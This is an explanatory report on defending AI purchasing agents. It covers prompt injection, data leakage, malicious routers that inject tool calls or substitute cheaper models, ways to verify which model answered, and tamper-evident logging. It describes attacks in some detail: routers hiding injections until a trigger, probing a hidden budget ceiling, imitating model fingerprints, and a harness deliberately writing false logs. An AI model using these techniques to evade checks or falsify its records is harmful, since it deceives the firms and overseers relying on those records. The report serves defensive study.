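One approach is to track where each piece of text came from. Surapani and colleagues recommend two separate records, one of who passed authority to whom and one of where information came from and where it may go. A tool appears in both. The agent needs permission to call the tool, but it shouldn't treat what the tool returns as authorized instructions. The software checks both records before a consequential action. For example, it lets the purchasing agent pay into an account if the account number came from the supplier's signed quote, but blocks the payment if the number came from a product listing, even though the agent has permission to pay.

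A simpler version marks outside text and instructs the model to treat it only as data. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines et al., 2024) reports that this cut the success rate of attacks from over 50% to under 2%, with little effect on ordinary tasks. But the defense still depends on the model following the instruction, because nothing outside the model enforces it.

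A reader model gives stronger protection because it can read the listings but can't call tools. It may only fill in a form with fields such as model number, screen size and price, and ordinary software rejects anything that doesn't fit. An instruction hidden in a listing then can't reach the purchasing agent unless the form has a free-text field, but the seller can still lie about details such as the screen size.

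CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, combines a reader model with tracking by origin. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan. A second model, without tools, extracts facts from outside text. Software then carries out the plan, tracks the source of every value and blocks actions that break the firm's rules. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test of agents under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The protection depends on the firm writing the right rules.

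Filters are meant to catch malicious text before the model reads it. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested a detector that cut successful attacks from about 58% to 8%. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 69% to about 41%, because it often flagged harmless text as an attack. A firm is likely to switch off a filter that loses it four in ten of the tasks its agent would otherwise complete.

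All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages for current models will probably differ. The success rates for marks and filters also hold only if attackers don't adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues designed attacks against twelve published defences, including spotlighting and several filters, and defeated most of them more than 90% of the time. A buyer can still use filters and marks to stop crude attempts, but it should rely on fixed software for anything that moves money, because a seller can't persuade that software to break a rule.

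The buyer should also know what a reported success rate covers. The rate Tripathi and colleagues measured, for example, covers all kinds of rule-breaking, so it doesn't show how well their system stops prompt injection.

### Controlling what the agent sends out

An agent can leak data without any attack, by including too much in a message. The buyer can't take the data back. Reid and colleagues point out that the receiving firm may also get the data without the conditions that applied to it, such as a customer's consent or a duty of confidence.

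Their first safeguard is to keep a separate context for each counterparty. If the buyer asks two suppliers for quotes, the agent handles each negotiation in its own session and sees only that supplier's messages. It can't tell the second supplier what the first one offered, either by mistake or because the second supplier asked cleverly. The buyer's software compares the two quotes outside both sessions. This separation also keeps the agent from using the first quote to bargain with the second supplier, which a purchasing officer might want. The buyer can allow that by passing a single approved fact into the second session, such as "we have a lower offer".

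Reid and colleagues also recommend that the agent work with placeholders instead of real values. The agent writes "deliver to ADDRESS", and separate software inserts the street address just before sending, but only if the recipient is entitled to it, as the supplier is and the catalogue firm isn't. Because the model never handles the real value, the router and the lab don't see it either. If the supplier's confirmation repeats the address, the software should also put the placeholder back before the model reads the message.

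Placeholders work for data that the agent only has to pass along. The $20,000 ceiling is harder to hide, because the agent needs it to judge an offer. The software could withhold the ceiling and report only whether a given price is within budget. But a manipulated agent that knew the ceiling was between $18,000 and $22,000 could find it to within $100 by testing six prices, halving the range each time. The software should therefore limit how many prices the agent can test in one negotiation.

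As a last check, a filter can search outgoing messages for data that shouldn't leave the firm. It will catch "$20,000" more reliably than "we could go about a tenth higher than your offer", which reveals nearly as much to the supplier. Agents may also leak details only after many messages. Reid and colleagues advise firms to test for leaks with hostile counterparties, in conversations as long as the real ones. A five-message test would be too short for a negotiation that normally takes three days.

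## Checking which model answered and whether the answer was altered

The buyer's agent also depends on text from the model, which arrives through the router. The buyer pays for a particular model, but the lab or the router may use a cheaper one. Even if the right model answers, the router may change the answer on its way back. These problems need separate checks, because ruling out one doesn't rule out the other.

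Suppose the model compares two approved suppliers and writes an order to the cheaper one, at $450 a monitor. A dishonest router could replace that supplier's name with the name of one that charges $490. The new total of $19,600 is still below the $20,000 ceiling, the order is in the correct format, and the buyer has no copy of the original answer.

### What 428 routers did

Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the buyer's encrypted connection ends at the router, which opens a separate connection to the lab. A request may also pass through several routers. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* explains that clients typically set up only the first router and can't see the rest.

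Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, measured how often routers abuse this position. They bought access to 28 routers from Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. A blog post on the full paper, *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), describes the procedure. The researchers opened an account with each router and ran an agent through it in an isolated environment, on tasks such as installing software and handling files. They carried out every tool call the router returned and watched the machine for unexpected connections and changes. A separate AI agent then reviewed the suspicious cases. The researchers counted an injection only if the router had turned a tool call into a command or software package that an attacker controlled.

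They also planted secrets, including credentials for Amazon's cloud service and the key to a small cryptocurrency wallet, to see whether anyone would use them. The table gives the blog post's breakdown of the results.

| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code | 1 | 8 |
| Hid the injection until a trigger occurred | 0 | 2 |
| Used planted cloud credentials | 0 | 17 |
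| Emptied the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

About 2% of the routers injected code. Most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and the study left out enterprise deployments, so this figure doesn't estimate the rate among services a large company would normally use. It may also undercount abuse within the sample. One router behaved normally for its first 50 requests, so a buyer who tried it ten times would have found nothing wrong. Another altered only sessions in which the agent ran commands without asking a person, and only for projects in two programming languages. Other routers may have had triggers that the tests never set off, or may have copied the planted credentials without using them.

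Two further experiments showed how traffic can end up with strangers. In one, the researchers leaked an OpenAI key in forums and chat groups used by router operators. Other people used it to generate 100 million tokens (the units of text that models process and labs bill for), and the traffic exposed more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the other, the researchers set up badly secured relay services as decoys. Router operators or resellers added the decoys to their own chains, sending about 2 billion tokens through them and exposing 99 credentials in 440 Codex sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent could already run commands without a person's approval.

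An honest operator can lose control of its router too. In March 2026, attackers released malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular open-source router, that collected credentials. A buyer that hosts its own router avoids relying on an outside operator but must still trust the software. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* describes a later LiteLLM flaw, fixed in August, that let any logged-in user make the router send its lab keys to a server of the user's choice.

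### Whether the agent notices

In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do with an altered answer. Their system, SIDEL, records a model's answers during an ordinary programming task, then replays them to the agent with one answer changed, which makes it easier to attribute any difference in the agent's actions to that change. They wrote 400 harmful tool calls and inserted them in four ways, ranging from replacing the whole answer to blending the call into smoothly rewritten text. They ran all 400 on three tasks for each of four coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode.

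None of the agents stopped any of the harmful calls, and stricter settings made no difference. Claude Code has a planning mode in which it should only read files, but that limit is an instruction to the model, so it doesn't stop a router from adding a tool call after the model has answered. Other settings had a model review the agent's actions, but the review requests went through the same router.

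The tasks often still succeeded. In tests with four models behind Claude Code, the injections lowered the success rate by 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points. A developer who checked only whether the program worked could easily miss the attack.

Fu and colleagues ran each combination of task and harmful call only once per setting, and they wrote the calls themselves, so their results don't show how often attacks succeed in practice. But evidence from other kinds of work supports their findings. In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed a single field in the answers sent to agents doing general tasks from the ASB benchmark. This misdirected the agent in 89.1% of tasks, compared with 42.6% for prompt injection.

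### Defences on the buyer's side

A firm's own software can screen each tool call before the agent acts on it. For example, an allowlist blocks commands that contact unlisted web addresses or install unlisted software. The next table combines Fu and colleagues' results with the blog post's account of Liu and colleagues' tests.

| Defence | Tested by | Attacks caught | Harmless calls affected |
|---|---|---|---|
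| Allowlist | Liu and colleagues | 100%, but none from an attacker who planned around it | 1.0% of harmless commands blocked |
| Screening for unusual calls | Liu and colleagues | 89% of plain injections, about half of evasive ones | 6.7% of harmless calls flagged |
| Allowlist | Fu and colleagues | 31% to 44% | 30% to 44% of all blocked calls were harmless |
| Review by a separate model | Fu and colleagues | 39% to 64% | 9% to 53% of all blocked calls were harmless |

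The two allowlist results differ because the tests contained different attacks. Liu and colleagues used commands that fetched files from unlisted addresses or installed unlisted packages, which an allowlist is designed to catch. Many of Fu and colleagues' 400 calls did something else, such as writing faulty code into a file. The false-alarm figures also can't be compared directly, because one is the share of harmless commands that were blocked and the other is the share of blocked calls that were harmless.

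Fu and colleagues sent the review requests straight to the reviewing model's provider, bypassing the router. Any buyer that uses a second model as a check should do the same.

Liu and colleagues also tested a log that records each request and response. The log does not stop a bad router, but a firm can use it later to work out which sessions passed through one.

A purchase is easier to check than a programming task. Fixed software can require that the payee is an approved supplier and that the price matches that supplier's signed quote. These rules would stop a payment to an unapproved supplier, but not the switch to the $490 supplier. To detect the switch, the software has to collect quotes directly from the suppliers and compare them itself, because the model's comparison passes through the router.

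None of these defences stops the router from reading the text. The buyer can keep secrets out of its requests, for example with the address placeholders described earlier, or use a router whose operator can't read the requests.

### Signatures from the lab

If the lab signed each answer, the buyer's software could detect changes to it before acting on it. No major lab appears to do this yet. Liu and colleagues reported in April that no provider protected its answers in this way, and Luo and colleagues found the same in May. *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register*, an August proposal (Flores, 2026), still assumes that model responses carry no verifiable statement of their origin. These accounts all come from outside researchers, so a buyer should also check its lab's documentation.

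Luo and colleagues built a signing system called sign-c. It signs only the parts of a message that determine what the agent does, such as the tool's name and inputs, after putting them in a standard form. Routers often reformat messages harmlessly, which would break a signature on the whole message. The buyer's software also records which connections should carry signatures, so a router can't get around the system by removing the signatures. In tests on a widely used router, the software rejected every altered answer and no genuine ones. Signing added 0.0167% to the response time, or less than two milliseconds for a ten-second answer.

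In a draft for the IETF, Flores proposes a seal that covers the exact text of the answer, the model's name, the time and a new random number from the buyer's software, so the router can't reuse an old answer.

The seal also contains a hash of the request the lab received, which lets the buyer detect whether a router changed the question. A router could, for instance, tell the model to prefer one supplier and then deliver the lab's genuine signed answer to the changed question. Routers also add instructions for ordinary reasons, so under the draft, software should report a mismatch but not refuse the answer because of it.

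A lab could run a cheaper model and still sign the expensive model's name, but Flores points out that the buyer would then have lasting evidence of the false claim. The name also has to be specific, because if a lab serves several variants under one name, the seal shows only that one of them answered.

### Judging a model by its answers

Until labs sign their answers, the buyer can look for a substituted model by studying the answers it receives. One way is to run a statistical test that compares answers from the router with answers obtained directly from the lab. Suppose the buyer asks each for a random animal 100 times. If 30 of the lab's answers are "otter" and only 5 of the router's are, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Some tests of this type need a copy of the model on the buyer's own machines, so they don't work for models that labs keep private.

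Another approach, fingerprinting, compares a service's answers with profiles of known models. *Knowledge Boundary as Fingerprint*, for example, uses questions near the limit of a model's knowledge, where both its correct answers and its mistakes are distinctive. A fingerprint can suggest which model is running, while a comparison with the lab shows only that something differs. But fingerprinting can't identify a model that nobody has profiled.

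Both approaches can give false alarms. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the right model may answer differently if the router adds instructions, changes the settings or reuses stored answers. Cheats can also avoid detection with methods such as GhostPrint, cited in the same paper, which trains a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint. And if the lab itself moves all its customers to a cheaper model without telling them, comparing the router with the lab will show no difference.

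### How many probes to send

A router may substitute the model in only some calls, which makes the substitution harder to find. Suppose it swaps 20% of calls, and a probe (a test question) exposes the substitute half the time that it reaches one. Each probe then detects the swap with probability

0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1,

and misses it with probability 0.9. The chance that at least one of *n* probes detects it is

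1 − 0.9ⁿ.

With 29 probes this is about 95%. If the router swaps only 2% of calls, the same confidence takes 299 probes.

The calculation assumes that the probes look like ordinary traffic. If the router recognises them and always sends them to the right model, even a thousand probes will not detect a swap. To disguise the probes, the buyer could insert the test question into real requests from past purchases. The calculation also assumes that each call has the same, independent chance of a swap. A router that swaps models only when it is busy would pass 29 probes sent at midnight, so the buyer should spread them over the week.

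The last assumption is that there are no false alarms. If each probe has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging the right model, 29 probes will flag an honest router about a quarter of the time:

1 − 0.99²⁹ ≈ 25%.

If the buyer waits for two alarms before it acts, it needs 46 probes to keep a 95% chance of catching the 20% swap, and it will wrongly accuse an honest router about 8% of the time. After a single alarm, the buyer has reason to send more probes but not to cancel a contract.

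### What audits of commercial services found

Wu and colleagues tested 20 services that resell access to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten charged less than the labs that make the models, and ten charged the same or more. The researchers chose questions that the official models answered correctly but several cheaper models got wrong. They sent matching batches of these questions to the services and the labs, then compared how often each answered correctly.

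Seven of the ten cheap services differed from the official model, as did two of the ten others. If price made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so a low price is only a weak warning sign. The test can't prove that a service substituted another model, because added instructions or changed settings could have the same effect. It covered only services that had an English interface and accepted a credit card or PayPal, so the results may not apply to the markets that Liu and colleagues studied.

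Wu and colleagues repeated the tests on 35 combinations of service and model 11 to 18 days later. Seven combinations gained or lost a warning between the rounds, and six services had warnings both times. A buyer should therefore repeat its tests after signing up.

Wu and colleagues found no confirmed injections in the 3,332 answers they screened. Liu and colleagues did find injections, but the two results are compatible because the requests in Wu's audit were simple and separate, and may not have triggered any. Four services returned tool calls when the request had switched tools off, although none did so in the second round, so the buyer's software should enforce such limits itself.

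The audit also found that five services reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the lab did for identical requests. At an assumed price of $5 per million, 60,000 extra tokens cost 30 cents a request, or $7.50 for a purchase that needs 25 requests. The services may have added hidden instructions or miscounted, and Wu and colleagues couldn't tell which. At the six services where they could see the account balance, the charges matched the reported usage to the cent, so checking the bill against the price list would not have revealed the extra tokens. To find them, the buyer has to send some of the same requests directly to the lab and compare the counts.

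Wu and colleagues cite two earlier audits that covered fewer services. One compared three unofficial services with the official models, and the other, GateScope, measured ten services for consistency, memory, billing and speed.

### Protected hardware and proofs of computation

Tests on answers provide only statistical evidence. Remote attestation gives more direct evidence by using hardware to report which software is running. The software runs in an enclave, a protected part of a processor that the machine's owner can't read or change. The hardware computes a hash of the loaded program and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip maker. The signed statement also includes a fresh random number and the enclave's connection key, which tie it to the current connection. The buyer's software compares the hash with an approved program's hash and sends its request only if they match.

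*The Proxy Knows Too Much* applies this method to a router. In its design, AEGIS, only the part that handles the text runs inside the enclave, while accounts and billing stay outside. The operator can see how long messages are and when they pass through, but can't read or change them. AEGIS blocked every type of router attack that Liu and colleagues had defined, and added about six milliseconds per request.

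The hash identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is safe, so someone has to inspect the source code and confirm that it produces the approved hash. AEGIS makes this easier by keeping the sensitive part to 851 lines. The buyer also has to trust the chip maker. The design doesn't cover physical attacks on the hardware or attacks that infer secrets from its activity.

AEGIS also assumes that the lab is honest, so it doesn't show which model answered. To show that, the lab would have to run the model itself in protected hardware and attest to its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The six milliseconds cover only the relay, so they aren't a guide to the delay this would add.

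A lab could instead prove mathematically which model produced an answer. It first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. With each answer, it supplies a proof that those weights, applied to the buyer's prompt, produced that text. Models usually choose words partly at random, so the proof also has to cover the random choices. If a router changed the answer, the proof would no longer match it.

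Such proofs are often called zero-knowledge proofs, a name people often use for any compact proof that a computation was correct (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*). Strictly, a proof is zero-knowledge only if it reveals nothing secret, which here would include the weights.

Checking a proof usually takes much less work than repeating the computation, but producing one for a large model takes far more work than generating the answer. If producing the proof took 1,000 times as much work, a two-second answer would need more than half an hour of proving on the same hardware.

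The buyer could reduce this cost by asking for proofs of only a few answers. The lab would first sign every answer, so that it couldn't change any after learning which ones the buyer had picked. If the lab had used the wrong model for 20% of answers, and a proof always revealed this, checking 14 randomly chosen answers would have about a 96% chance of exposing the lab.

The next table compares the methods.

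| Method | What it can show | Whom or what the buyer must still trust | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical comparison | The answers differ from the lab's | The lab, as the source of the reference answers | Extra queries | The router recognises the probes, or added instructions cause a false alarm |
| Fingerprint | The answers resemble a known model's | The people who made the profiles | Extra queries | A weaker model imitates the fingerprint |
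| Signed answer | The lab sent this text and named this model | The lab | 0.0167% more response time in sign-c | The lab signs a false model name |
| Attested router | The router ran approved code | The chip maker, the code's reviewers and the lab | About 6 milliseconds per request in AEGIS | Someone attacks the hardware, or the lab runs another model |
| Attested model | An approved program ran with particular weights | The chip maker and the reviewers | Protected hardware for the whole model | Someone attacks the hardware |
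| Proof of computation | Particular weights produced this text from this prompt | The proof software, and the link between the weights and the advertised model | Much more computing than the answer itself | The software has a bug, or the lab commits to the wrong weights |

For an ordinary $18,000 order, the buyer may not need any of the last three. It could connect directly to the lab, which removes the router as a source of changes and takes no extra computation. If it needs a router to switch between labs, it could choose an operator it can hold to a contract, and send regular probes.

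### When the right model is wrong

Even a perfect proof that the named model wrote an answer does not show that the answer is correct. If the model misreads a delivery date, as in the earlier 5/11 example, every signature, attestation and proof will still be valid, because the model did produce that answer.

Even when the right model answers and nobody alters its answer, its inputs may be false. If the catalogue lists a 24-inch monitor as a 27-inch one, the model can reason correctly and still order the wrong size. A successful prompt injection can pass both checks too, because the named model did process the planted text and write the harmful order.

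The buyer therefore has to check the order itself. Its software can compare the screen size with the maker's specification and show the employee the delivery date, with the month written out, to confirm. These checks work whichever model wrote the order, and they would also catch a change a router had made to the size or date.

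## Keeping records that no single firm controls

Suppose the monitors arrive with an invoice for $19,200, or $480 each, although the buyer has paid $18,000. The buyer, the supplier and the payment firm each look up the order in their own log. Nobody has tampered with the logs, but they show different prices and times.

| Log | Time in the log | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | 10:02:07 | Sent order B-311 for 40 monitors at $18,000, with the hash of the quote |
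| Payment firm | 15:02:31 | Paid the supplier $18,000 for the buyer, payment P-552 |
| Supplier | 15:05:20 | Sent a revised quote for 40 monitors at $19,200 |
| Supplier | 15:06:12 | Accepted order S-884 for 40 monitors at $19,200 |
| Supplier | 15:06:34 | Received payment P-552 of $18,000 |

At face value, the payment firm paid almost four minutes before the supplier accepted the order, and the buyer had ordered five hours earlier. The firms can clear up most of this in four steps:

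1. They put the times on one scale. The buyer's log uses local time, five hours behind the others, so the order went out at 15:02:07. The logs put four minutes between the sending and the arrival of payment P-552, but such payments take a few seconds. The supplier's clock is therefore about four minutes fast, which puts its revised quote at about 15:01:20 and its acceptance at about 15:02:10.
2. They match the entries. The number P-552 appears in two logs, so those entries clearly belong together. B-311 and S-884 have no number in common, and the firms can pair them only because the quantities agree and the times are close. If the buyer had placed two orders for forty monitors that morning, this would be a guess.
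3. They check which quote the order used. The supplier computes the hashes of both its quotes, and the one for $18,000 matches the hash in the order.
4. They look for the revised quote in the buyer's log and find nothing.

The last step remains in dispute because the three logs don't show whether the message was lost in transit, the buyer's software dropped it, or the supplier added the entry later to justify the invoice.

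Better logs would have made the first two steps unnecessary. Li and Xia want each firm to number its own entries and to name the request or entry that each one answers, so that nobody has to work out the order of events from clocks. Entries also need enough detail to reconstruct each action. *Auditable Agents* (2026) calls this fidelity and separates it from coverage, which means only that the action appears in the log. If the supplier had logged "sent revised quote" without the amount, the action would be covered, but nobody could tell how much the supplier had asked for.

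### Agreeing what would settle a claim

Firms also argue about what their logs prove. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Yue Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes settling four things before anyone opens a log: the policy and its version, the actions and period in question, the records needed and who writes each, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The verdict can be that the records support the claim, contradict it, or leave it undecided.

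In the paper's invented example, a firm says a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. To make this claim checkable, the paper limits it to emails with attachments sent in March and requires a prior approval that names the recipient and the file. The agent, the server that issues approvals and the mail gateway each keep a log. For one email, all three logs agree. For another, the agent's log shows only a click in its own chat window and the server's complete log has no approval, so this one email contradicts the claim. A third email has no identifier shared across the logs, and the server has lost its log for that hour, so nobody can tell whether an approval existed.

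Such a claim is much easier to refute than to support. If the supplier claims that it always charges the quoted price, one overcharged order would disprove it. To support the claim, the supplier would have to match every order with its quote and show that no order is missing from the records.

### Logs that their owner signs

The simplest protection is for the supplier to sign each log entry, which exposes changes by outsiders. But the supplier holds the signing key, so it can rewrite the log and sign it again.

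A hash chain can expose changes a supplier makes to its own records, but only if someone else holds one of the chain's hashes. Each entry includes the hash of the one before, so if the supplier changes entry 40, it has to recompute every later entry to make the chain fit again. Software can do that in seconds. But if the buyer has kept the original hash of entry 60, the recomputed hash won't match it, and the buyer will notice when it compares the two.

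Neither method helps if the entry was false from the start. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to aider, a coding agent, and made aider write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out one of the model's replies, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

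### Receipts from the other side

The party at the other end of an action can write its own record of what happened. When the catalogue firm answers a search, it can sign a receipt stating what it received and what it returned. The buyer's agent can't forge the receipt because it doesn't have the catalogue firm's key. The co-signed delegation records described earlier use the same idea.

Dai and colleagues measured how much a second record helps by keeping a ledger of everything that passed between the model and the harness, the software that runs the agent and writes its log. They then compared the two records to find entries that were missing from the log or that appeared only there and so had been invented. In a test with rules fixed in advance, this comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean logs.

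People and models that had only the log did much worse. On another set of 115 altered logs, two language models each detected 49% of the alterations. A third detected 85%, but it also flagged 42% of the unaltered logs. A human panel detected 37%. Using a stronger model to read the supplier's log is therefore a poor substitute for a record from someone else.

The researchers ran the ledger themselves and had no stake in what it showed, whereas the second writer in the monitor purchase is a firm with its own interests. It also matters which firm signs. The price dispute lacks a receipt, which has to come from the buyer because the buyer was supposed to receive the revised quote.

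### Proving one entry among a million

The buyer could lose its receipts, or the supplier could claim that the buyer stole a key and forged them. A public append-only log guards against both by keeping copies of the receipts outside the two firms. Anyone can check that the log's operator has not changed or removed old entries.

The log may hold a million entries from thousands of firms. A Merkle tree lets a checker confirm one entry without downloading them all. The operator hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until a single hash, the root, is left. Eight hashes, for example, become four, then two, then one.

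To prove that entry 3 belongs to this tree, the operator supplies three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the joint hash of entries 1 and 2, and the joint hash of entries 5 to 8. The checker hashes entry 3, combines the result with each of these in turn, and compares the final hash with the root. If anyone had changed entry 3, the two hashes would differ.

Each extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. Since

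2¹⁹ = 524,288 and 2²⁰ = 1,048,576,

a million entries need 20 levels, and the proof needs 20 hashes. With SHA-256, a standard method that produces hashes of 32 bytes, the proof takes up

20 × 32 = 640 bytes.

A list of all one million hashes would take 32 million bytes. For a billion entries, the proof grows to only 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

The proof depends on both firms having the same root, but a dishonest operator could keep two trees and give the buyer one root and the supplier another. Many public logs therefore use witnesses, independent parties that sign each new root. If both firms accept only roots that the same witnesses have signed, the operator can't maintain two versions without the witnesses' help.

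### Notarized Agents

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, combines receipts with a public log in a protocol called Sello. For the monitor purchase, it would work like this:

1. The buyer's token includes a public encryption key that belongs to the buyer. The token's signature covers this key, so the agent can't replace it with another.
2. The supplier checks the token and handles the order. It then writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of what it received and what it sent back.
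3. The supplier encrypts the receipt so that only the buyer can read it, signs it and sends it to a public log.
4. The buyer later searches the log for its token's hash. It checks the Merkle proof and the supplier's signature on each receipt, then decrypts it.

Figuera assumes an attacker who controls the agent and the machines it runs on, and who can rewrite any log kept there. It also assumes that the attacker doesn't have the supplier's signing key or the buyer's decryption key, and that at least one of the services the agent calls is honest. These assumptions suit a buyer that rents its agent from another company and doesn't fully trust that company's logs.

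On a laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took about 0.28. A receipt is 467 bytes, and the buyer could check 100,000 of them in about 32 seconds. Figuera used a simulated log on the same machine, so these times don't include network delay. A supplier could avoid most of that delay by answering the agent first and submitting the receipt afterwards.

The protocol also limits the damage from a stolen signing key. A thief could backdate a false receipt, but the public log records when it arrives. Once the supplier reports the theft, the buyer rejects every receipt that entered the log after the reported time.

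Sello can't detect an action that involves no participating service, because nobody writes a receipt for it. A supplier that colludes with the agent's operator can sign a false receipt. The log's operator can also hide receipts by returning, say, only ten of the twenty that match a search, and those ten will pass every check. The buyer can reduce this risk by having suppliers submit receipts to several logs, or remove it by downloading the whole log and searching that copy.

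Sello's biggest problem is adoption, which Figuera puts at zero. He admits that services have no reason to issue receipts. One of his suggestions is to tie receipts to payment, which a buyer placing an $18,000 order could demand. The protocol also gives the buyer evidence of what its agent did but gives the supplier no evidence that its revised quote arrived.

### Anchoring a log on a blockchain

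A public log still needs an operator and witnesses that both firms accept. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) instead uses a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together. The recorder logs each action with details such as what the model proposed, which rules applied, who approved it, what ran and what changed. It links the entries in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree for every group of, say, 100. It then hashes the tree's root together with the result for the previous group and puts the 32-byte result on the blockchain, while the entries stay with the firm.

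The attacker in this design takes over the agent's machine at some point and then tries to change its history. Bindschaedler and colleagues tried each kind of tampering at ten places in a log of 10,000 artificial events.

| Tampering | Caught by hash chain alone | With Merkle trees | With blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
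| Reordering entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping two versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The 90% means that the chain missed one place in ten. That place was the last entry in the log, which has no later entry to expose a change. If a log has two versions, each passes every internal check because each is consistent. The conflict shows only when somebody compares the log with a hash stored elsewhere.

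Recording an event typically took 48 microseconds and 512 bytes. Storing the hashes for 100,000 events in groups of 100 would cost about $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The researchers measured the computing work on a test network and assumed the fees, so the real price will vary. At one event a second, an attacker could still rewrite up to the last 100 seconds of history. Groups of ten would cut this to ten seconds but raise the price on the cheaper network to about $23.

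The recorder misses any action that bypasses it, and it can't verify that entries are true once an attacker controls the machine. A firm can also delay storing its hashes on the blockchain, which gives it more time to rewrite recent entries. If the firm loses the entries, the hash shows only that a log once existed.

Bindschaedler and colleagues think a blockchain is justified when the parties haven't agreed on a neutral intermediary beforehand. Firms with a contract could name a public log or a timestamping service in it, which may be simpler and cheaper. The researchers didn't compare their system with either.

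Anchoring also leaves the firm as the only author of its log. If the supplier had anchored its log at 15:03, the buyer would know that the supplier hadn't invented the revised quote a week later, when the dispute began. But the supplier could still have written a false entry at 15:01. A receipt signed by the buyer would prove more, even if the supplier kept it in an ordinary folder.

| Design | Who writes the record | What it adds | What it still misses |
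|---|---|---|---|
| Signed log | The firm itself | Shows whose log it is | Rewriting by the firm |
| Hash chain | The firm itself | Exposes rewriting if another party holds a later hash | False or missing entries |
| Receipt | The firm at the other end | An account that the first firm can't forge | Collusion, and actions that reach no participating firm |
| Public log with witnesses | Whoever submits entries | A shared history that the operator can't quietly change | Entries that nobody submitted or that a search leaves out |
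| Blockchain anchor | Usually the firm itself | Proof that a record existed by a certain time, without an agreed operator | False or missing entries |

### An envelope that every firm adds to

Even good receipts are hard to use if they are spread across six companies' systems in six formats. Reid and colleagues describe two arrangements. Participants can share a tamper-evident log, or each can keep signed records. Li and Xia's proposed evidence envelope can work with either.

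The envelope starts with a fixed manifest that describes the task, lists the firms involved, and states what the evidence is for and where to send a challenge. Each firm then adds signed statements that refer to the manifest and to earlier statements. No firm can change or remove another's statement, and a firm can correct its own only by adding a new one that refers to the old one. For the disputed order, the envelope might contain the following.

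| No. | Firm | Statement | Refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supplier | Quotes $18,000 for forty monitors | Manifest |
| 2 | Buyer | Authorises its agent to order at $18,000 | 1 |
| 3 | Supplier | Raises the quote to $19,200 | 1 |
| 4 | Buyer | Orders at $18,000 | 1, 2 |
| 5 | Supplier | Accepts the order at $19,200 | 3, 4 |
| 6 | Payment firm | Has paid $18,000 | 4 |
| 7 | Buyer | Disputes the price and denies receiving the revised quote | 3, 5 |

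A reader can see within a minute that statements 4 and 5 are based on different quotes. If the buyer and supplier had both checked the envelope at the time, their software could have stopped the purchase at statement 5, before the payment. Whoever settles the dispute adds statement 8 and leaves the others in place, so later readers can see what each firm originally claimed.

In one of Li and Xia's scenarios, a customer's software records that it blocked an action, while the provider's system shows that the action took effect. The checker compares the times, the links and any evidence from outside the two firms. If these don't resolve the contradiction, the envelope keeps both accounts and marks the matter as open.

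The envelope doesn't reveal whether a statement is missing. If the supplier stores the envelope, it could show an auditor a copy without statement 7. Each firm should keep its own copy of every signed statement or send each statement's hash to a public log. A signed statement can also be false, as the dispatch notice was in the earlier example.

### Entries that nobody wrote

A broken hash can reveal that a log entry was changed, but not that an entry was never written. Yue Zhao and colleagues prove this limit by comparing two cases. In the first, an agent places two approved orders and logs both. In the second, it also places a third, unapproved order and doesn't log it. The log is identical in both cases, so no examination of the log alone can tell them apart, even if the log is signed or anchored.

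Entries also go missing by accident. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, rejects a reply in which the model makes several tool calls at once, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, tool calls were missing from the logs of 19 of its 28 runs with one model, though the logs looked complete. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that records can also be lost when several processes write to the same log at once. With two processes, 9.66% of the records vanished without an error message, and with eight, 31.32% were lost. Sending all entries through a single writing process, as Agent Flight Recorder does, avoids this kind of loss.

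Two firms that trade regularly can catch many gaps in their records by comparing totals. If the buyer counts seven orders totaling $126,000 this month and the supplier counts eight totaling $145,200, they know to look for a missing $19,200 order.

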